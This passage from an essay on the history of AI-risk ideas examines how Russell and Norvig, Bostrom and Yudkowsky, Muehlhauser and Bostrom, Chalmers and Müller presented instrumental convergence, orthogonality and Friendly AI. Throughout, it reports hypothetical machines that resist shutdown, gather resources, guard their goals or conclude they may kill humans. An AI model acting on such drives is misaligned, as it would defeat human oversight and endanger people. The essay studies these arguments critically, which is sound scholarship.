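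Students therefore saw two instances of the instrumental convergence thesis, but not the general claim. The conclusion is also narrower than Omohundro's argument, in which a robot has a reason to resist being switched off even if it can't alter itself. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom had not yet named, is present only as an assumption, since both programs are extremely capable and have goals unrelated to morality.

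Russell and Norvig describe Friendly AI less accurately. They present Yudkowsky's challenge as one of "mechanism design", with a system of checks and balances. In economics, mechanism design means writing rules, such as those of an auction, that lead people pursuing their own interests to produce the result the designer wants. In the comments on *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a LessWrong post, one reader objected that Yudkowsky had not said this. Another replied that the wording was good enough for beginners, but the first pointed out that five earlier pages of the book explained mechanism design. The objection seems right, because Yudkowsky's chapter is about finding one safe design and knowing why it is safe.

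The textbook also warns against giving a machine a fixed utility function. A powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine that can revise its values might notice that people think it moral to kill annoying insects, partly because insects' brains are primitive. Since human brains are primitive compared with its own, it might conclude that it may kill humans. This example challenges the expectation that intelligence brings morality, because the machine goes wrong by extending a principle that people seem to accept. A Kantian could answer that it has extended the wrong principle, since humans can reason about what to do and insects can't.

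Russell and Norvig were sympathetic to the warnings but did not belong to the group that had issued them. They thank Yudkowsky and Omohundro for comments, but also Selmer Bringsjord, who later compared belief in the singularity to religious faith. A LessWrong reader called the textbook's coverage the biggest boost they could think of to the legitimacy of Friendly AI. That was plausible around 2010, but the legitimacy it gained was among computer scientists.

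### The Cambridge handbook

Frankish and Ramsey (2014), in *The Cambridge handbook of artificial intelligence*, placed the chapter on ethics at the end, after chapters on subjects such as learning, robotics and artificial life. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who wrote the ethics chapter, had circulated a draft in 2011. They thank the editors for detailed comments on an earlier version and mention no outside referees.

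Most of the draft is about issues other than catastrophe. It opens with the example of a bank whose program recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The program isn't given applicants' race, but it turns down black applicants and accepts equally qualified white ones. An auditor might find that it is using applicants' addresses, but only if it is a kind of program people can inspect. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that algorithms with social duties should be transparent, predictable and hard to manipulate, and that somebody should be responsible when they fail.

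They then explain why general AI needs a different kind of safety test. The designer of a toaster can imagine what will happen inside it. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its chess moves, because a program that played only moves they had thought of would have played no better than they did. They could be confident only that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Designers of a general AI would be in the same position in every area of life, so they would have to verify what the machine was trying to do instead of checking each possible action. Shulman and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion in Tokyo from their distinction between rules and goals.

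The middle of the chapter is about what people might owe to machines. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that if two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, it makes no moral difference that one is made of silicon. They also discuss cases that have no human equivalent, such as a court sentencing an uploaded person, who runs a thousand times as fast as a brain, to four years in prison. The prisoner would experience 4,000 years if the court measured the sentence by the calendar, but would be released after about a day and a half if the court measured it by the prisoner's experience.

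The draft discusses superintelligence last. Bostrom and Yudkowsky present Good's argument and say it is a mistake to ask whether AIs will be good or evil, because the term "AI" covers a vast range of possible designs. They say the right reply is "Exactly which AI design are you talking about?" This prepares a reader for the orthogonality thesis but doesn't state it. A reader could accept that many designs are possible and still think that all the highly intelligent ones would be moral, and the draft doesn't argue against that view.

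Bostrom and Yudkowsky present only part of the convergence thesis, and they present it as reassuring. They answer Kurzweil's claim that intelligence is impossible to control with Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi, who they say would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people. They also cite Omohundro for the claim that most self-modifying minds will probably keep their goals. They don't mention that such minds would also have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, although the paper they cite makes both points. A student would have learned that a machine's first goals might last, but not why a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous.

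An AI with lasting goals raises the same difficulty as the textbook's machine from 1800. If Archimedes had built an AI that permanently held the morals of ancient Greece, it would still approve of slavery. Making its values change at random wouldn't help, because most random changes would be foolish. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore want a machine that becomes more ethical than its makers, and ask how one built by Archimedes could recognise at least some of our ethics as progress. They think we need to understand the structure of ethical questions as well as we understand the structure of chess.

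Chess, however, has an agreed rule for who has won. If there are moral facts, they could serve as a similar standard, but it is then a further question whether a superintelligence would discover them unaided and act on them. If there are none, someone has to explain what makes one change in values an improvement and another merely a change. The chapter brings students to the dispute over moral realism without mentioning it.

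### Seven pages in Think

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) state both theses and endorse them without reservation in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. The seven-page article appeared in *Think*, a Royal Institute of Philosophy journal subtitled "Philosophy for Everyone", and went online in December 2013.

They write that advanced AIs "will have" goals of preserving themselves, acquiring resources and improving themselves, because these are useful for almost any set of final goals. In 2012, Bostrom said only that many agents were likely to pursue such things, and he discussed exceptions at length. In this shorter version of the argument, they infer what machines will want directly from what would be useful to them, an inference that Gallow and Thorstad later attacked. They also write that a machine trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis "would want to take the resources we depend on".

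Muehlhauser and Bostrom give two reasons why machines might overtake people suddenly. One is a "computing overhang", in which the software for general intelligence takes so long to write that hardware is very cheap by the time it is finished. Suppose that the price of computing halves every two years, and that the software arrives 20 years after people could first have afforded to run one human-level program. For the same money they could then run 1,024 (2^10) copies. This argument requires only that the software arrive later than the hardware, not that machines improve themselves. Chalmers also thought that software was the main obstacle.

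The other reason is self-improvement, which they derive from the convergence thesis. A machine that is as good as we are at designing AI will improve itself because a cleverer machine is better at reaching its goals. This partly answers Chalmers's worry that intelligent machines might be able to build better ones but not want to. But a machine that wants to protect its goals also has reason to be careful, because unless it knows how to make a more intelligent version of itself that keeps those goals, it faces the same problem its makers did.

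They reject the suggestion that more intelligent machines would be more moral, arguing that a search for good plans can serve any goal. They conclude that intelligence and motivation are "logically orthogonal" and call the supposed link between intelligence and morality "sheer anthropomorphism". They add that clever, immoral people are easy to find.

The charge of anthropomorphism applies to someone who expects a robot to be kind because clever friends are kind, but not to Kant's followers, whose claim that morality binds every rational agent doesn't depend on any resemblance to humans. The clever villains are also limited evidence, because someone who thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine would be moral can reply that no human has been intelligent enough. Bostrom had given three better answers in 2012, but the article omits them. Its four notes cite neither his 2012 paper nor Omohundro,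 so readers would have had trouble finding the case for either thesis.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom are better on whether people should mind being replaced by machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec had called future machines our "mind children". They reply that not everyone would call a family happy if the children killed and ate their parents. They add that even someone willing to sacrifice humanity for a greater good would have to work hard to ensure that the result was worth more than a mass of computers calculating pi. This reply assumes only that machines won't automatically value something worthwhile.

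The article ends with a list of useful work, including outreach to attract more money. It names the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute as the two bodies working most directly on the problem. It also says at the end that Muehlhauser ran the first and Bostrom the second, so readers could see that they were getting the advocates' case.

Müller cited the *Think* article in his 2014 editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, as an example of trying to make a superintelligence friendly. He then quoted Yudkowsky's advice to "resist the temptation to spread quantifiers over all possible minds", and argued that we should be just as reluctant to generalise about all possible intelligent systems. The *Think* article's claim about "almost any set of final goals" is a generalisation of this kind. It can be defended, since it allows exceptions and comes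 with a reason, but defending it requires an account of which goals count and how to weigh them, which a seven-page article for beginners had no room to give.

### An anthology and an encyclopedia

The second edition (2016) of Susan Schneider's *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, a collection first published in 2009, gave readers a more open treatment by reprinting Chalmers's singularity article. Schneider had co-written a commentary on the article for the symposium, objecting to the idea that a person could survive uploading. In the introduction, Chalmers says that readers need to think about how intelligence relates to value before they can say whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad. He thus presents the orthogonality thesis as a question. His argument for the explosion doesn't use the convergence thesis either, because he accepts that the machines' own disinclination might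 prevent it.

Chalmers quotes the same passage from Good as Russell and Norvig do, but ends the quotation before Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. A reader of the anthology could therefore think Good was simply enthusiastic about the machine. Two pages later, though, Chalmers himself lists "an end to the human race" among the dangers.

A student of ethics in 2015 could read about the philosophical problem behind the orthogonality thesis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2006 entry on moral motivation, though the amoralist in that entry is a human being. The encyclopedia's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* came out only in 2020. Müller, who wrote it, had organised conferences and run a survey with Bostrom, but had also doubted in print that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals.

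Müller's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry begins with AI systems as tools that people make and use. It covers privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, human-robot relations, employment and autonomy before it turns to ethics for the machines themselves. In the newer version, he recommends thinking of AI as "decision-machines", perhaps as implementations of rational choice, and cites Russell. This is close to Omohundro's picture of a machine that maximises expected utility. It is compatible with Müller's earlier doubts, because in 2014 he distinguished real goals from a merely technical utility function. He also remarks in the newer version that which problems in AI ethics people consider important often depends on the context they come from.
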